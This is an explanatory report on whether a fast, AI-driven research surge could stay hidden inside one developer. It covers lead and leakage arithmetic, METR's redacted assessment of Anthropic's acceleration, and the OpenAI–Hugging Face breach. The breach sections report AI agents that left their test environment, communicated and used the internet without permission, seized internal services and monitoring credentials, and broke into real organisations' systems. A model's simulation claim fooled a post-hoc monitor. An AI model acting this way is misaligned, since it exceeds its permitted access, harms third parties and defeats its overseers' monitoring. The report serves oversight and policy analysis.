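A sceptic can reply to the last point that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those because developers also use the savings to train bigger models. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen a great deal, yet algorithms have kept improving.

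Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of the two changed as wages and chip prices changed. When they counted raw computing power, the two replaced each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (anything above 1 allows a surge). When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, the level at which more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

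The study had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how much computing power goes to research, from OpenAI in 2024, and they applied the same ratio to every company and year. In effect, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the study can't test Davidson's claim that it fell.

Other evidence favours the sceptics. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. According to an automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, r drops by a factor of about three, to below 1, if computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input.

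Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the limit would matter only late in a surge. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%. The worked case needs roughly a 1,600-fold gain in six months, a slightly faster pace for half as long. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and a colleague reviewed the possible bottlenecks, did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

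A fourfold speed-up on fixed chips is therefore possible but unproven. Better data would help a good deal in settling this. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which a developer could run with its own staff.

### How the gap grows

Suppose the developer does reach that pace. Let L be its lead at the start, m its research speed-up, k the rival's speed-up and t the length of the surge in months. Some of the extra advances may leak to the rival, and s is the share that does. The gap at the end, in months of progress at the normal pace, is:

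L + (1 − s)(m − k)t

For the invented developer, L is 3, m is 4, k is 1.5 and t is 6. With no leakage, the gap is 3 + 2.5 × 6, or 18 months. If half of the extra advances leak, the gap is 10.5 months. The table shows what happens when other assumptions change one at a time.

| Change to the case | Gap after six months |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| Half of the extra advances leak | 10.5 months |
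| All of the extra advances leak | 3 months |
| The developer's speed-up is only 2 | 6 months |
| The rival's speed-up is 3 | 9 months |
| The rival begins a fourfold surge of its own after two months | 8 months |
| The rival steals the newest model after four months | 5 months |

Leakage slows the growth of the gap, but the original lead remains even if every extra advance leaks. The size of the speed-up matters at least as much as leakage. A speed-up of 2, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, produces only a third of the gap.

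The initial lead contributes only three of the 18 months, but it also determines how soon the rival can start a surge. At a speed-up of 1.5, a rival that is three months behind takes two months to reach the point where the developer began. If it can then move just as fast, the gap stops growing at eight months. With a lead of one month, the gap would stop growing at less than three months. A narrow lead has much the same effect in the AI Futures Project's story with close rivals, where it leaves OpenBrain little room for secrecy.

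In calendar time, however, the rival is catching up. It started three months behind the developer. When both companies are surging, an 8-month gap in progress means that the rival reaches each milestone two months after the developer, even though the difference between their best models has more than doubled. Two months may not matter much in a race to release a product, but they could matter a great deal if one company's model can break into the other's systems.

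### The leads that developers have now

The best company could realistically have a three-month lead over the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long such models take to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on METR's data.

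The true lag may be longer. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on tests with private ones. This is likely because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen.

The leading companies are closer to one another. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google both scored 53. Points on this index do not convert directly into months of lead, but the scores do not suggest that any company was far ahead.

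These figures all compare models that companies have released or are about to release. They would look the same if one developer were using a much better model internally, so they cannot rule out that a surge has begun. They are better evidence of how quickly rivals match an advance once it is on the market.

### How advances reach rivals

The simplest way for confinement to fail is for rivals to accelerate at the same time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that all the major American developers would automate much of their research during 2026, and that each would soon have an effective workforce in the hundreds of thousands. If so, k would rise along with m. Rivals could accelerate without stealing anything, because they can buy similar chips and are working on the same problems.

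A large gap therefore depends on an advantage others can't quickly reproduce, such as more computing power or a method that is hard to guess. It also depends on the surge being abrupt. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that they thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and that people were wrong to imagine somebody will get it working one day. If the process is gradual, several companies would probably speed up together.

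Staff who change employers take ideas with them, which has helped keep AI companies at similar levels of capability. This may work less well in a surge. The new employer needs time to test what a recruit remembers, and when AI systems make most of the discoveries, each employee understands a smaller share of them. If progress is four times faster than normal, a researcher who takes three months to change jobs also misses what would normally be a year of progress. Departing staff could still tell outsiders that a surge was under way, since that would take far less technical detail than reproducing it.

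Theft of the weights closes the whole gap at once, unlike a slow leak of ideas. In the worked case, the gap has reached 13 months when the thief copies the newest model in month four. It then falls to zero and grows back to 5 months by the end, if the rival's speed-up stays at 1.5. That speed-up is probably too low for a rival that now has the developer's own automated researchers. Computing power would limit the rival, as it limits DeepCent in *AI 2027*.

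States are the most capable of stealing a developer's secrets, and a state that succeeds has good reason to keep quiet. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the atomic bomb while the American public knew nothing of the project. Theft may therefore end a developer's advantage over one rival without informing anyone else.

Rivals can also learn from published papers and from products. One common method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. The company must be able to query the better model, so a developer can prevent distillation of its best models by no longer releasing them. Today's lag of three or four months arose in a market where copying is possible, and the lag could be longer for a model that nobody outside the developer has used.

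No one knows how much leaks in total, and the worked case's figure of one half is only an assumption. Field and colleagues found the argument that secrets always get out, through staff, spies or parallel discovery, in only three of their 25 interviews. That count doesn't measure how much leaks.

### Whether a developer would want to withhold its models

A developer that had a surge could still choose to sell the results. The interviews by Field and colleagues are the most direct evidence on what researchers expect companies to do. The team invited 182 people and spoke with each of the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

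Field and colleagues found participants through papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations rather than by random sampling, and people who had thought about self-improvement were probably more willing to talk. One researcher, working alone, identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories.

The interviewees largely agreed on the early stages but disagreed about what comes next. Seventeen described AI that first helps with coding and gradually becomes able to do research on its own. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research. The academics were generally more sceptical, but not all of them were. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance, while a professor saw no obstacle to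 automating a PhD student's work.

The figure of 17 participants who expected companies or governments to reserve advanced research models for themselves comes from the paper's abstract and does not match the main text. In the main text, only 20 participants gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances. By this count, which is the safer one to use, withholding was a common expectation but not a consensus. Participants generally used "internal" to mean that the public would not have the model, though government agencies might.

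The two main reasons for withholding were the wish not to help competitors, which came up in 12 interviews, and scarce computing power, which came up in ten. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling it to customers would be a poor use of it. Spending on internal use has since risen at OpenAI. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from about $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. Security came up in six interviews, including the fear that others would misuse or reverse-engineer a model.

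The main argument for release, the need for money, also came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder said secrecy was less likely than people think, because holding a model back is expensive and developers must raise another $20 billion or so every year. A company that disappoints its investors cannot buy its next generation of chips. Four interviews included the related point that AI developers know little about most other industries and can earn more by selling to firms that do.

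Competition strengthens this pressure. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer that stopped improving its products would soon be charging more than its rivals for a product that was no better. Some interviewees thought a research group inside a large technology company could afford to withhold a model for longer than a company that depends on selling its models.

But a developer can earn revenue without releasing its best model. One interviewee expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper versions for customers. In the worked case, the developer makes 24 months of progress in six months. Its rival starts three months behind and makes nine months of progress in the same period, so the rival's best model ends up six months of progress ahead of the developer's starting model. To stay competitive, the developer has to sell a model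 only slightly better than the rival's, so it can keep almost 18 months of progress to itself.

Customers would notice nothing strange, because products would improve only a little faster than usual. The danger is that the developer might later release its strongest model, or lose control of it, exposing the public to 18 months of progress at once. Ord warns that such jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate ability.

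## Anthropic in 2026: what an outside evaluator found and could not publish

A developer's internal records can show a surge that would not be visible in its products. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal records. METR published its estimate in November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The case began in February with a smaller dispute, partly about a staff survey.

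### The February report

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on how dangerous its own models are. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

METR criticised this argument in May. It thought the survey of how staff used the model showed little about risk, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Its own earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

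METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Opus 4.6 was on the market by then, METR had tested it, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field. With Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results. For a model that stays internal, an outside evaluator may have only the developer's evidence.

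### Two versions of the August report

A new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in July, sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, explains the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. This measure differs slightly from research speed-up, which compares progress with what today's pace would be without AI.

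Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of them, Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than the company's best product, and that Anthropic had no plan to release it. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Press coverage, such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), said the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) credited the company with revealing much that it did not have to, assuming it had not silently left out the worst.

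*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR received. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

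The public statement accurately gave Anthropic's best guess, but "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests some remaining margin, and the private estimate left almost none. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It is also hard to see what technical secret Anthropic would have revealed by admitting that the factor might already exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

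### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave them forecasts of a future model's results, according to METR's list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free model usage, which it used mostly for data analysis.

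METR had more access and independence in the November assessment than in its other recent work on Anthropic's models, and it alone controlled the methods and conclusions. METR's (2026) summary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and one staff interview, and Anthropic could edit the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

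The access still had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

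Brinsa points out that the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff was especially useful data. With those dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

### What METR's numbers mean

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how quickly they have risen since.

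| METR's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth of the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% confidence interval for that estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The range of estimates under other reasonable choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The estimate with all developers' models included |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence |
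| About 80% | AI's share of the current acceleration, in METR's judgement |

A rate of 1.9 means that the twelve months after October 2025 brought about 23 months of progress at the earlier pace. The confidence interval allows only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of models or for assumptions about the tests. An index of this kind has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and the scores do not fully determine that. METR tried several assumptions, and most of them fitted the data about equally well, but they gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

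METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's own index may understate how well the company was doing before October 2025, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is too low.

Models that outsiders couldn't test affected the result. Mowshowitz argues that one could still claim, from released models alone, that progress jumped once with the Mythos models and then continued at its old rate. Adding the newer unreleased models makes a lasting change in that rate more likely. Adding them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

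Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. Progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. But Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so their conclusion probably doesn't just reflect their expectations.

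The 80% figure is a judgement about causes, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR thinks AI accounted for most of the extra pace by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

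AI's share of the increase also affects the research speed-up. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, and the speed-up is 1.9 divided by 1.2, or about 1.6. In that case, what Anthropic told the public in August could still be true. But if ideas have become harder to find, the pace without AI would be lower than 1.2, and the speed-up would be larger.

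The acceleration still depends on people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers at the company described "signs of life", or hints that it might soon do so.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic has published a much larger figure than METR's. In the second quarter of 2026, its average contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Researchers also read, think, plan experiments and wait for results, so their total output must have grown by less.

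A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, gives a rough idea of how much less. It raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI has not helped with the other half, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it could not make up for any of the shortage, a researcher freed from all coding would have at most twice as much time for everything else, and could use at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code rules out that case, unless much of the new code is useless.

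Computing power limits the gain further. If researchers' work has a weight of 55% and computing power 45%, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress and the pace of the other half is unchanged, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The code figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's April estimate that its acceleration was well short of a doubling.

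Some of the code may also be padding. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains after correcting for that has little value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold, the gain for researchers is 1.6-fold, and algorithms improve only 1.3 times as fast. Padding is a weaker explanation for the recent growth, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

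Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling of overall progress and calculating how much faster researchers would have to work. For overall progress to double without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally, the speedup for researchers must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the required speedup for researchers today may be about ten times.

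That is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October, when they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The match is weak support for her calculation, because people voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

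According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Easier coding therefore widens the search for ideas, which can speed up research, though many experiments yield nothing worth keeping.

### The threshold and the securities filing

In early November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR's two documents came out on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted version, argued from the published part that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment saying it had met the threshold.

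The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newly released Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading. Readers still do not know whether Anthropic believes its progress has already doubled.

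Almost four months passed between 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold, and the announcement. At twice the old pace, that is about eight months of ordinary progress. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press) and argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Readers would have known the direction of change, but not that a month earlier the company's private estimate had been close to 2.

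Anthropic announced the crossing in an amendment to its prospectus because it was about to sell shares to the public. A developer that raised its money privately would not have a prospectus in which to make such an announcement.

### What Anthropic removed, and its reason

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text without METR's agreement. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists what the evaluators saw but could not describe publicly. According to Bot Mutiny, it includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details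 of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential details that might help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

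This reason is serious because a rival that learned which methods had worked, or which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome, could save months of experiments. Several developers might then accelerate together, leaving everyone less time for safety work. Someone who wanted AI progress to slow down could reasonably approve of such redactions.

The redactions also protect the company's commercial advantage shortly before it sells shares, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. The argument is stronger for a description of a training method, which could help a rival directly, than for an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving, from which a rival would mostly learn that acceleration is possible. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the 1.97 figure in November, which suggests that the number was not very useful to competitors.

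The redactions matter most for judging what happens next. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation depends heavily on there being no bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing.

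METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement on these points "much more than would be ideal", and METR itself had to trust that Anthropic's records were complete. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders debate the conclusion on equal terms, but it probably wouldn't settle the matter. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain after seeing it.

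### Confirmation by invitation

A team of fewer than three full-time people produced the best public estimate of a developer's acceleration in eleven weeks. Outside measurement is therefore feasible and takes fairly little staff time when the developer cooperates. Anthropic is not the only company to let evaluators in, since METR has worked with several others on pilot risk assessments.

But METR could not insist on anything, and its findings did not oblige anyone to act. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could only report it. Even if METR had become convinced in August that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, it could only have told the company and waited to publish. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in this position a reason to be careful.

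Developers also choose whether to invite evaluators, so the openness of those that do is little evidence about the rest. A company trying to hide a surge would have no reason to give METR its benchmark scores. Outsiders could then study only its released models, and Anthropic's acceleration was harder to see in the models it had released. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That would give officials the evidence without revealing it to rivals, but they know what to ask for only because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish a list of what was missing.

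## OpenAI's unreleased model and the Hugging Face breach: do accidents give warning?

Anthropic decided how much METR could see and publish, but outsiders learned about one of OpenAI's unreleased models by accident. They found out in July 2026, after OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published when its staff first noticed something wrong, so the breach offers a rare chance to check the argument that accidents will warn society about dangerous AI in time.

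### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Nothing is public |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue | Nothing is public |
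| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, rebuild it and resume testing | The maker of the software learns of a flaw in it |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody notices the breach | Hugging Face detects an intruder and shuts it out |
| 16 and 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is safe | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI model |
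| 19 and 20 July | A new alert leads investigators to the breach | Hugging Face learns that the intruder came from OpenAI |
| 21 July | The tests have stopped | The public learns that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 28 July | The main model has been out of use for three days | The public learns that OpenAI never meant to release it |
| 5 August | Outside investigators are at work in the company's offices | The public learns that agents had earlier breached OpenAI's own systems |
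| 26 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run is on hold | The public learns that staff saw warning signs in May and June |

Knowledge was scattered even within the company. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and on-call staff saw them again in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know that the message channel existed or why it mattered. If an official had asked them then what had gone wrong, they would probably have described a software flaw and an outage.

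Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was, but suggested that it ran on either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open-weight model that had none. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

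OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a worried customer. Two days later, activity on OpenAI's own network triggered an alert that had no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

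OpenAI admitted its models' role five days after Hugging Face's notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to its product GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI researchers disclosed more in a talk on 5 August, which Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covers. The missed signs became public three weeks after that, when OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

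### A model that OpenAI never meant to release

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that only a small number of employees used the prototype, for internal research, and that its training had encouraged persistence and collaboration among agents.

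OpenAI was not going to release the model, but for a week outsiders could assume from the phrase "pre-release model" that it was headed to market and that the usual pre-launch checks would have covered it. A rule that took effect only on release would never have applied to this model, however long OpenAI kept using it.

Outsiders learned how good the model was at breaking into computers from the breach itself, and had little other evidence. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) pieced the story together the day after the admission from three public documents: a May paper introducing the cybersecurity test, Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's post. None of them named the unreleased model.

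The outside investigation gave more detail about the agents' behaviour but not about the model's other abilities. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work. They could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer could either, because it had encrypted the model and restricted access. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model.

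The investigators' report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI had limited its scope. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators were also not to judge how the company had handled the warnings. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what its staff noticed and when. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside can tell whether it is complete.

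METR also notes that it had no mandate to examine whether the prototype might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. This would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, since a model can shape its successors even if no customer ever uses it.

The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and Sol agents repeated parts of the attack. The gap between the internal and public models may therefore have been small, so the breach does not show that OpenAI was hiding a surge in capabilities. Even so, outsiders did not know that the internal model existed.

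### Why accidents might give warning

The argument for expecting a warning is that developers release models gradually, each somewhat more capable than the last, and some of these models fail and do limited harm. Outsiders would learn from these failures what the technology can do, and governments and companies would then take precautions before a much stronger model could fail in the same way.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the political reasoning behind this. Governments are used to reacting to events, and they find it hard to justify strict rules against a technical risk that nobody has seen. After an accident, pauses and compulsory oversight, which look politically impossible today, might be open to discussion.

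For early failures to serve as a warning, outsiders have to see them, and enough time must pass before a catastrophe. The failures must also resemble the later danger closely enough to teach the right lesson, and people have to act on that lesson.

An intelligence explosion confined to one developer most directly threatens the first two of these premises, because the developer's staff may be the only people who see an accident and everyone has less time to react. It also weakens the resemblance, because the failures outsiders see come from products several generations behind the newest model.

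Some people use "warning shot" only for harm done by a model already in public use. By that definition, the Hugging Face breach was not a warning shot, and a fully confined intelligence explosion could not produce one. OpenAI uses the term more loosely and calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Accidents that no victim noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but some other victims in 2026 did not. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of real organisations in three incidents across 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

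The search had also missed some records. In August, staff assembling material for METR to review found another set of tests with internet access that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then extended its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, at least seven months after it happened.

These incidents are strong evidence against the premise that outsiders see the failures. Models entered real organisations' systems, and for months neither the developer nor the victims it was able to contact knew. One of the models was again an internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

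They also give the optimists some support. OpenAI's disclosure of one visible accident led Anthropic, a competitor, to look for and find four hidden ones, which it published although no victim had complained. Other reports followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet during the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta also said one of its models had broken into real systems during testing.

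It is harder to judge how far OpenAI's disclosure depended on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July was independent of Hugging Face, and the credentials that investigators found the next day would have led them to the company anyway. But the breach had been over for six days by then. Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the authorities, and it held evidence that led back to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. The signs from May and June did stay inside OpenAI for weeks, though more likely because staff failed to understand them than because they hid them.

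The agents' heavy traffic also crashed an internal service on 4 July, which led to the first serious investigation. On 19 July, less than three hours after a monitoring tool raised the alert, agents obtained that tool's credentials. A system that avoided crashing servers and dealt with the monitoring first might have left OpenAI much less evidence to find.

Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents. During the Mythos 5 incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. One of the monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident because it treated this claim as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

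All of these accidents involved a break-in, so in principle the victim could notice. The harms that people fear most from a confined intelligence explosion might have no outside victim. If a model sabotaged safety research, or secretly shaped its successor to serve its own aims, no other company would find an intruder in its logs. The developer's own staff would have to notice, and in May and June OpenAI's staff saw the signs without understanding them.

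### Six weeks at four times the normal pace

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, lists conditions an event must meet to be a useful warning. It should be sudden and make an impression, because people can get used to gradual change. It must also come early enough for people to react while prevention is still possible. The Hugging Face breach met the first two conditions fairly well. Whether a similar accident would come early enough depends on how fast the developer is moving.

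OpenAI published its full account just over six weeks after the breach ended, which is quick for an investigation of this size. That delay is tolerable at the normal pace of progress. In the worked case, where the developer's research goes four times as fast, about six months of normal progress would happen in those six weeks. A year's worth would happen in the three months between the first sign in late May and the August report, and well over two years' worth would happen before Anthropic's January incident came to light.

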